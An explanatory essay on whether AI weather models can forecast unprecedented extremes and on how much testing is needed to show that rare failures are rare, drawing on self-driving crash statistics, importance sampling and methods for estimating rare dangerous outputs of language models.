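Weather forecasting is a good test of extrapolation because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. These equations apply to record-breaking storms as well as ordinary ones, so they provide the assumption that extrapolation needs. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, and they forecast days ahead by repeating that step. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

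Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They chose FourCastNet, which is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

- all the data;
- the data without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
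- the data without a random quarter, but with all the strong cyclones;
- the data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each set, which took about 700 days of processor time on A100 graphics chips. They then tested all 25 on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They defined these as cyclones with a pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5, since stronger storms have lower pressure.

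The models trained on all the data forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, although they underestimated it. The models trained without a random quarter of the data did the same, so having less data was not a problem in itself. The models that had never trained on a strong cyclone mostly predicted pressures no lower than about 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that was already stronger than anything in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm, but it reached Category 5. But they were about as accurate as the other models on global weather and weak cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

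The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, because storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these examples did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, whereas storms at higher latitudes draw theirs mainly from temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. A model may therefore have trained on thousands of examples of a particular pressure and still fail to predict how a tropical cyclone with that pressure behaves.

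Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong cyclones from one basin predicted that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts put the pressure well below 970 hectopascals. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the full-data models on three of 13 storms there, even though their training data lacked about half of all the strong cyclones.

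The comparison is unusually clean because the models differed only in their training data. Sun and colleagues also ruled out one explanation for the failure, that the models had not learned the balance between wind and pressure around a cyclone's centre. The full-data models violated this balance about as badly and still forecast the storms much better. But the experiment covered only one fairly old model and one kind of event. It also removed Categories 3 to 5 from the training data, so the models had to extrapolate a long way. They might have been able to forecast Category 5 storms after training on everything up to Category 4.

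### When an event is new only to one place

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain, about as much as it usually gets in a year and a half. One station recorded 259.5 millimetres in 24 hours, apparently a national record.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three AI models had forecast this storm, whose rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for the region. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to a review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Sun and colleagues attribute this success to similar storms elsewhere in the training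 data, and call this kind of forecasting translocation. Extrapolation, by contrast, would mean forecasting a storm stronger than any similar one in the world's records.

Translocation, a form of transfer, can greatly reduce the amount of data a model needs. Suppose a kind of storm strikes a region once in a thousand years on average. A 37-year record, the length of FourCastNet's training data, has a 96% chance of containing no such storm in that region. If 100 regions have such storms independently and at the same rate, their combined record will contain 3.7 on average, and the chance that it contains none is only about 2.5%. The p in N = k/p is then the event rate across all the places the model can learn from, which may be a hundred times the local rate.

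Whether an event is new to a model therefore depends on the training data from all regions, not just the local record. A temperature that would be a record in London is ordinary in Baghdad, so it lies within the range of the training data. The model may still fail to forecast it in London, because a heatwave may develop differently there, just as low pressure does inside and outside the tropics. But the model may also have learned from heatwaves in places more like London. For a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, there is no comparable example from any region.

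### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on many thousands of local weather records at once in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although neighbouring places often broke theirs in the same event.

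Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near a certain local value, and infer that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In an earlier version of the study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), they expected AI models that forecast probabilities to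 have similar difficulties.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that the comparison was unfair. The AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's highest temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A forecast of 39 °C has the smallest expected squared error. A model that gives this forecast won't predict a record, even if it has correctly learned that the chance of one is 50%. HRES simulates one possible future, so it can predict 42 °C.

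This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken. If the temperature is 42 °C, the average forecast is 3 °C too low. A simulation that picks one of the two outcomes at random is exactly right half the time and 6 °C too low the other half. It is also 3 °C too low on average, but its root-mean-square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues use, is larger, at 4.2 °C. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that it was warmer than the average of the physics-based ensemble in over 80% of record cases, whereas a random member of the ensemble would be warmer only about half the time.

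Part of HRES's advantage may come from the data used to check the forecasts. Weather stations do not cover the whole globe, so studies usually check forecasts against a reconstruction such as ERA5 or against HRES-fc0, the state of the atmosphere from which each HRES forecast starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against HRES-fc0. When they also checked versions of two AI models against HRES-fc0, HRES still did better on record-breaking events.

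Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 with both references. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES was the most accurate when measured against HRES-fc0. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference. The finding that physics-based forecasts are better on records is therefore more secure for wind than for temperature.

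They also point out that larger errors on more extreme records don't prove there is a cap. Suppose a model correctly forecasts an average of 38 °C for many similar days, and the actual temperatures vary around it. The forecast is 3 °C too low on days that reach 41 °C and 4 °C too low on days that reach 42 °C. The error grows because the researcher has selected hotter days. But this selection affects every forecast, so it doesn't by itself explain why the errors of HRES grew much less.

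### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer test uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same day that represent different possible outcomes. If 20 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 40% chance of a new record. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction based on its past errors, because weather services usually do this before publishing a forecast.

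| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in record probabilities, three days ahead | Observed records for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The ranges cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The third column shows the reduction in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). The corrected physics ensemble completely missed as few records as the AI models did, so the raw ensemble's high miss rate came largely from errors that a simple correction can fix. But the correction also made the ensemble predict too many records, and the AI models gave better probabilities overall.

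The choice of reference matters here too. The table uses HRES-fc0, and only about half of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in HRES-fc0. Measured against ERA5, neither the AI models nor the physics model was consistently better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records entirely and the physics ensemble missed 62–63%. This is good evidence that the AI models were better at forecasting record heat, although the gap was much smaller than in the table.

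This is weaker evidence that the models can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues define records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Some of these records may therefore have been no hotter than weather in its training data for the same place. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

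Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records over 1979 to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at every forecast length from two to ten days. Two days ahead, their scores on heat records were 18% to 34% better. When only records broken by at least two standard deviations of the local year-to-year variation counted, their advantage rose to 55% to 62%.

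The AI models gained this larger advantage mainly by giving extreme heat a low probability on the many days when it did not occur, whereas the physics ensemble predicted it about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases when it did occur, WeatherNext 2's errors were 18% larger than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but those 28 cases matter more to a community facing an unprecedented heatwave. They are too few to establish which forecasts are better when such heat occurs, and they may come from only a handful of heatwaves. The results for extreme cold are more encouraging. In the 203 cases when it occurred, all four AI models had smaller errors than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's were roughly half as large.

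Three of the AI models beat the physics ensemble on wind records in general, but two of them lost their advantage in ten-day forecasts of the most extreme winds. The small version of GenCast did worse throughout.

The two studies also differ on the physics ensemble, which predicted too few heat records in one and far too many extreme ones in the other. The studies used different reference data, grid sizes and definitions of a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that part of the AI advantage may arise because ERA5 supplies the records, and the physics ensemble has a slightly different climate from ERA5. Most of the advantage on extreme heat remained when they checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0, but ERA5 still defined the records.

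### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

Heat is easier to forecast than the centre of a cyclone, so success on one may not carry over to the other. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. They could compare FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with the physics ensemble on 41 storms from 2025, and FGN forecast the location better for about 90% of them. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in forecasts up to several days ahead, while the physics ensemble came closer to the reference.

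In their study of removed cyclones, Sun and colleagues offer a likely reason for the difference. A cyclone's track depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare, so models trained without strong cyclones still forecast tracks about as well as the others. Peak winds depend on a small region near the centre, and the training data contain few examples of very strong winds there.

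The training examples may also be wrong. Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the highest winds in cyclones. FGN and GenCast first trained on ERA5 and then on HRES-fc0, which has stronger winds, but their forecast storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. More years of ERA5 would not correct this, because they would contain the same error. The weak winds in the forecasts are therefore not clear evidence that the models failed to extrapolate. FourCastNet underestimated strong cyclones even when its training data included storms of similar strength.

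The forecast storms were realistic in other respects. Stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently in FGN's forecasts (rank correlation −0.83) as in the HRES-fc0 reference data (−0.88). FGN learned this even though its training scored each variable separately. A model can therefore learn the relationship between wind and pressure in a cyclone and still forecast storms that are too weak.

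### Why these results are compatible

The AI models that beat the physics ensemble on record heat were forecasting events new to a particular place and month, and their training data may have contained similar heatwaves from elsewhere. FourCastNet failed on storms unlike any in its training data, but did much better when the data included similar storms from another ocean. The Dubai forecasts fit the same pattern. Most of the heat results may therefore reflect translocation, although neither study included a search for the earlier heatwaves the models might have learned from.

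The argument about average forecasts does not explain FourCastNet's failure. Training on squared error could make its storms too weak, but all 25 models were trained that way, and only those with no strong tropical cyclones in their training data fell so far short of Category 5. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in broadly similar ways. This is plausible but untested for the newer ensembles. Wessel, Van Velthoven, Chalumeau and their colleagues all used models trained on their normal data, without removing the strongest events. Training GenCast or FGN without strong cyclones would show whether a model that forecasts probabilities gives storms stronger than any it has trained on a realistic chance or, like FourCastNet, predicts that they will weaken.

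The closest experiment so far is in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which describes StormGen, an AI model that generates storms. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods, judged by duration and peak intensity together, from the training data. These included Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the initial rainfall of each missing storm and instructed it to generate an extreme one. Many of the generated storms had more extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity than any in the training data. An AI model can therefore produce events outside the range of its examples, at least for this kind of rain. But the developers specified that the storms should be extreme, whereas a forecaster has to work out when an extreme storm is coming and how likely it is.

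Other researchers still regard unprecedented events as a weakness of AI forecasting. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls it a fundamental limitation that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data. It also points out that replacing physics-based models altogether would remove the source of most of the AI models' training data and of the starting point for each forecast.

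Combining an AI model with a physics-based model can work better than using either alone. The 2026 review of extreme-weather forecasts describes a study of the July 2023 floods in North China, in which a regional physics-based model produced useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to three days ahead. When the researchers took the weather at the edges of the region from Pangu-Weather, an AI model, instead of a global physics-based model, the forecasts were useful up to 8.5 days ahead. Pangu-Weather supplied the large-scale weather, which is common in its training data, and the regional model calculated the extreme rain. Physics-based models can also simulate extreme storms that are missing from the historical record, so that AI models can train on them.

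## How much testing it takes to show that a system rarely fails

Showing that a driving system rarely kills anyone requires counting failures over a large number of miles, and the safer the system is, the more miles this takes. Because fatal crashes are so rare, a company may wait years to learn how often its cars kill someone, and the cars may have become safe long before anyone can show it. A system could learn to brake for fallen riders from a hundred staged examples, but those examples would not show whether it causes a death once in a hundred million miles or once in a billion.

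### The rule of three

If a system fails f times per mile on average, its chance of driving n independent miles without a failure is about e^(−fn), just like the chance of finding no fallen riders in a sample of scenes. A tester uses this formula in reverse, to work out how high f could be if no failure has occurred. When fn is 3, a failure-free test has a probability of only about 5%. A tester who has seen no failures in n miles can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most

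3/n.

The rule of three says how low a failure rate a test without failures can demonstrate. With 95% confidence, the limit is about three divided by the number of trials. A thousand miles without a failure therefore support a claim of at most three failures per thousand miles, and showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

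In July 2026, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the rule of three, their true rate could still have been as high as 7.9 incidents per million miles. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that human drivers in four American cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). At that rate, the chance of driving 380,000 miles without such a crash is 21%. The comparison is rough because a "notable incident" may not be the same as a police-reportable crash, but Tesla's record at that point was compatible with driving better than people, about as well, or somewhat worse.

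### Matching human drivers and beating them

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

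A fleet could be safer than human drivers and still fail this test. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A test that permits one death, to allow for bad luck, needs about 435 million miles to give the same confidence.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers usually takes far longer. Let h be the human rate and A the proportion by which the fleet reduces it. For a test that wrongly declares an improvement 5% of the time at most, and detects a real one 80% of the time, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to about

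miles needed = 6.2 × (1 − A)/(A² × h).

Showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take just over 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 99. That gap of 25 has to be distinguished from random variation of about 10 in the fleet's count, so a smaller test would often miss it. Showing a 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles, but showing that the death rate had halved would take only about 1.1 billion.

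| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the human rate or better, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, but the rate had fallen by 2013, so a fleet shown to meet the 1994 standard would have needed testing again. A regulator could instead require evidence only that the cars are not much worse than human drivers. Showing this would take fewer miles if the cars were in fact much better.

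Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars. When they wrote, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Their arithmetic is still correct, but their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars now looks small.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October, according to *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (新浪汽车, 2026). Infobae reported in *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that the June total was 50 million miles higher than in the company's previous report, and that the fleet had about 4,000 vehicles. If the fleet drives about 50 million miles every three months,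 it covers RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The last column of the table is calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
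| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 |

Three serious crashes are enough to show a large reduction, because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. By chance, a fleet could have three crashes if its true average over that distance were anywhere from less than one to nearly nine. The true reduction is therefore probably between about 85% and 99%, if the human figure is right.

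Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths alone and does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires. If Waymo's cars cut the death rate by 80%, a test would need about 580 million miles to have a better than 80% chance of showing some improvement. At 50 million miles a quarter, reaching that total would take roughly another year and a half after October 2026. These estimates are only a guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

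A good overall record also doesn't show that a system reduces every kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the numbers were 9 and 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

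The reliability of these percentages depends on the human benchmark. People do not report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures are not corrected this way and still show a reduction of 82%. Infobae mentions another objection, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. In a study of insurance data with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which suggests that the age of the cars matters little. Comparing Waymo only with attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

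The IIHS study, a more independent check, found that over about 50 million miles Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The researchers started with the crashes that companies must report to the government and kept only the 22% that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The evidence that Waymo reduces injuries on its usual streets is strong, but a single percentage may not hold in a new city.

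The result of the crash comparison should certainly not be applied to a new kind of road. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reported that California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service in November 2026. One car had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to overtake police officers holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department cited similar incidents going back to May. Although the crash comparison covers hundreds of millions of miles, it contains no information about this failure, because it leaves out freeways and counts only collisions. The cities it covers also get hardly any snow.

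Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each version. If a version drove 50 million miles and was as safe as human drivers on the same streets, it would have about 11 serious crashes, so a count of zero would be good evidence that it was safer. At the national death rate, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is only about 0.5. A company that changes its software every few months could therefore use this method to check each version for serious injuries, but not for deaths.

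### Tesla's supervised miles

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). He had earlier said six billion, according to Electrek. His new figure is close to RAND's 8.8 to 11 billion miles, but RAND was estimating the miles needed to measure the death rate or show a 20% improvement, while Musk was estimating the miles needed for training. His figure is also hard to derive, because the number of examples in the data depends on how rare the event is. Ten billion miles would contain about 100 examples of an event that happens once in 100 million miles, but only about one of an event that happens once in ten billion.

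Tesla's customers have since passed the threshold using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers and brakes while a person watches and stays ready to take over. Carscoops reported that when their total reached 10.03 billion miles, Tesla still had no unsupervised version to offer them. By late November 2026 the total was 18 billion miles, about 7.2 billion of them in cities, and the latest billion had taken little more than three weeks, according to *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. This counts against the idea that a fixed number of miles was what Tesla lacked, but it doesn't show that the data were useless, since Tesla does run some cars without supervision.

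Supervised driving has covered enough miles to measure crash rates precisely. Tesla Mag reported in *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* that cars using the system drove 9.48 billion miles in North America over twelve months and had 1,579 collisions serious enough to trigger an airbag or other restraint. That is one collision about every six million miles, with a statistical error of 2.5%. Tesla estimates that the average American car has one about every 660,000 miles, and that Teslas driven by hand with their safety features on have one about every two million miles.

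However, these figures measure a driver and a computer working together. Suppose the computer alone would crash once every 100,000 miles, and the driver prevents 59 of every 60 of those crashes. Together they would crash once every six million miles, the same rate as a computer that drove that safely without help. Counting supervised crashes cannot distinguish these two cases, even over billions of miles. The comparison with Teslas driven by hand is fairer than the one with the average car, but people may switch the system on where driving is easier.

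Only unsupervised miles show directly how the computer drives alone, and Tesla has far fewer of them. Its robotaxis reached one million in early September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. In December, Tesla claimed over ten million autonomous robotaxi miles but did not say whether that included supervised trips, as Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Ten million unsupervised miles would be plenty to compare injury crashes with those of human drivers. Comparing deaths would take more than 27 times as many miles, even if nobody died.

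### What each nine costs

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving until 2022, has described progress as a "march of nines". He said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, that every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as getting to 90% did, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

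By the rule of three, each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as much test data. Showing that a system succeeds on 99% of miles takes 300 failure-free miles, 99.9% takes 3,000, and 99.9999% takes 3 million. Human drivers complete about 99.9999989% of miles without a death, which is nearly eight nines. The number of nines depends on the unit, and the same drivers have about one fewer when reliability is measured per ten-mile trip.

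The tenfold growth in test data follows mathematically for anyone who proves reliability by counting failures. Karpathy's rule, however, is one engineer's recollection, and no published record tracks a team's effort through several nines. Waymo's figures cover an improvement of only about a third of a nine. An example on its safety page uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, so the rate roughly halved, from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. Part of the drop may reflect new cities or changes in how Waymo counts crashes, and other drivers cause some of the remaining crashes however well Waymo's cars drive.

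Each additional nine of reliability can take the same amount of engineering work and still need ten times as much data to prove, because a fleet that has already been built produces more miles without more engineers. If the fleet's mileage also grows by a steady percentage each year, every tenfold increase takes the same length of time, so for a while each nine might take equally long to prove. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million miles on public roads and one year to drive the next ten million. It now drives that far in a few weeks.

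Such growth has a limit. Showing that a fleet had a thousandth of the human death rate would take 275 billion failure-free miles. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so this would be about a month of all US driving, and one further nine would take most of a year. Training data could run into a limit sooner. For a learner that memorises separate cases from a long tail, each nine can take a hundred times more data. To keep the work per nine constant, the work of finding and labelling each example would have to fall nearly as fast as the amount of data grows. Karpathy's rule therefore seems plausible for a company with a quickly growing fleet and quickly improving tools, but others can't rely on it.

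### Making dangerous events common in a simulator

Testers can avoid the tenfold growth by using importance sampling, the standard way to test without waiting for dangerous situations to occur at their natural rate. They make a dangerous situation common in a simulator, then give each resulting crash less weight, in proportion to how much more common the situation has become.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the system being tested crashes on 1% of those drives and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million drives. Measuring that rate to within about 10% requires observing 100 crashes, which would take about 100 million ordinary drives.

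Suppose the simulator makes a car cut in on half of all drives, 5,000 times as often as in real driving. In 20,000 simulated drives there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, so the weighted total is 0.02. Dividing by 20,000 drives gives the correct crash rate, one in a million. Seeing 100 crashes at the real cut-in rate would take about 100 million drives, 5,000 times as many.

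The method works this well only if the tester knows which situations cause crashes. Suppose the system also crashes once in every million drives that have no cut-in, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then two per million. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 simulated drives have no cut-in, so there is a 99% chance that none of them shows such a crash. The tester then reports one per million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. In the other 1% of tests, a crash without a cut-in does occur. It counts double because drives without a cut-in are half as common in the simulator as in reality, and the estimate jumps to about 100 per million. Although the estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, almost every individual estimate is wrong.

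The difficulty is greater in real traffic because a drive involves many vehicles making many decisions. If the simulator doubles the probability of each of 100 small decisions, the weight for the whole drive is 1/2^100, and a few drives with unusually large weights can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng warn that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex scenes for this reason, and say that many testing methods therefore cover only short episodes with a few moving objects.

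The same two researchers and their colleagues developed a way around this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained a neural network to control the simulated traffic around the car under test. To measure the crash rate efficiently, the network learned when another vehicle should do something dangerous and what it should do. To avoid the curse of rarity in training, they removed the uncritical moments from the data and joined the critical ones together, so that the useful information was dense. In testing, the simulated vehicles behaved normally most of the time, and only the few altered decisions changed the importance weights.

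Feng and colleagues report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating natural traffic. If that speed-up applied to RAND's 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, which also used importance sampling, reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain simulation. The two results are not directly comparable, because the methods were tested on different tasks and speed-ups of this kind tend to be larger when crashes are rarer.

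Feng and colleagues also tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounding it with virtual traffic. This is more realistic than a full simulation because the steering, brakes and road are real. But virtual traffic is a poor test of whether the car's cameras would recognise a rider lying in the road.

However much simulation speeds up testing, the estimate can only be as accurate as the simulator's model of ordinary traffic. If sharp cut-ins happen on one drive in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimate in the example above is ten times too low, and running more simulated drives won't correct it. Someone still has to observe real traffic to find out how often people cut in. This is much less work than counting crashes, because cut-ins in the example are a hundred times more common than the crashes they cause, and a million real drives would contain about 100 of them. Checking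 whether the system crashes on 1% of cut-ins, and not 5%, is harder.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show how its system affects the rate of fatal crashes, so it has also used simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence that the system would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. The simulations cannot reveal deaths that only an automated car would cause, because they only cover crashes that humans had.

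### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models face a similar gap between testing and use. If a developer tries 10,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answers, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations. Developers do have one advantage over car companies. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, including those it does not produce, so a developer can see how close a prompt came to causing a failure, not only whether it did.

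In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query leads to a particular unwanted output. They can calculate it from the model's token probabilities when the output's wording is fixed, or estimate it by running the query many times. They then use a result from extreme value theory to fit a curve to the highest values in the test and extend it to a much larger number of queries. The procedure resembles estimating a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels.

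Suppose the most dangerous query in 10 has a 10^(−16) chance of eliciting an unwanted output, the most dangerous in 100 has a 10^(−8) chance, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10^(−4) chance. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no unwanted output. But if the pattern continues, the most dangerous query in a million will have a 10^(−0.5) chance of eliciting one, or about one in three.

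The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, for behaviours that included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Most forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the correct value. An insurer would consider that a large error, but the forecast is still a useful warning for a developer whose test found nothing. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those that people will send. Users who search for a dangerous prompt are not drawing queries at random, so they may find one much sooner than the curve predicts.

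Wu and Hilton (2024) study a harder version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always output the most probable next token, so a given input either always produces the rare output or never does. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token on inputs drawn from a precisely defined random distribution, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, and that many random inputs would more often than not produce no examples of the token.

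One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely and corrects for having favoured them. Another, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal numbers, and uses that distribution to calculate how often the model should output the rare token. Both were more accurate than counting how often the token appeared in a sample, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But as in the cut-in example, its estimate will be too low if some unusual kind of input triggers the output and the search never finds it. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input, but it depends on the fitted distribution being right far beyond the data.

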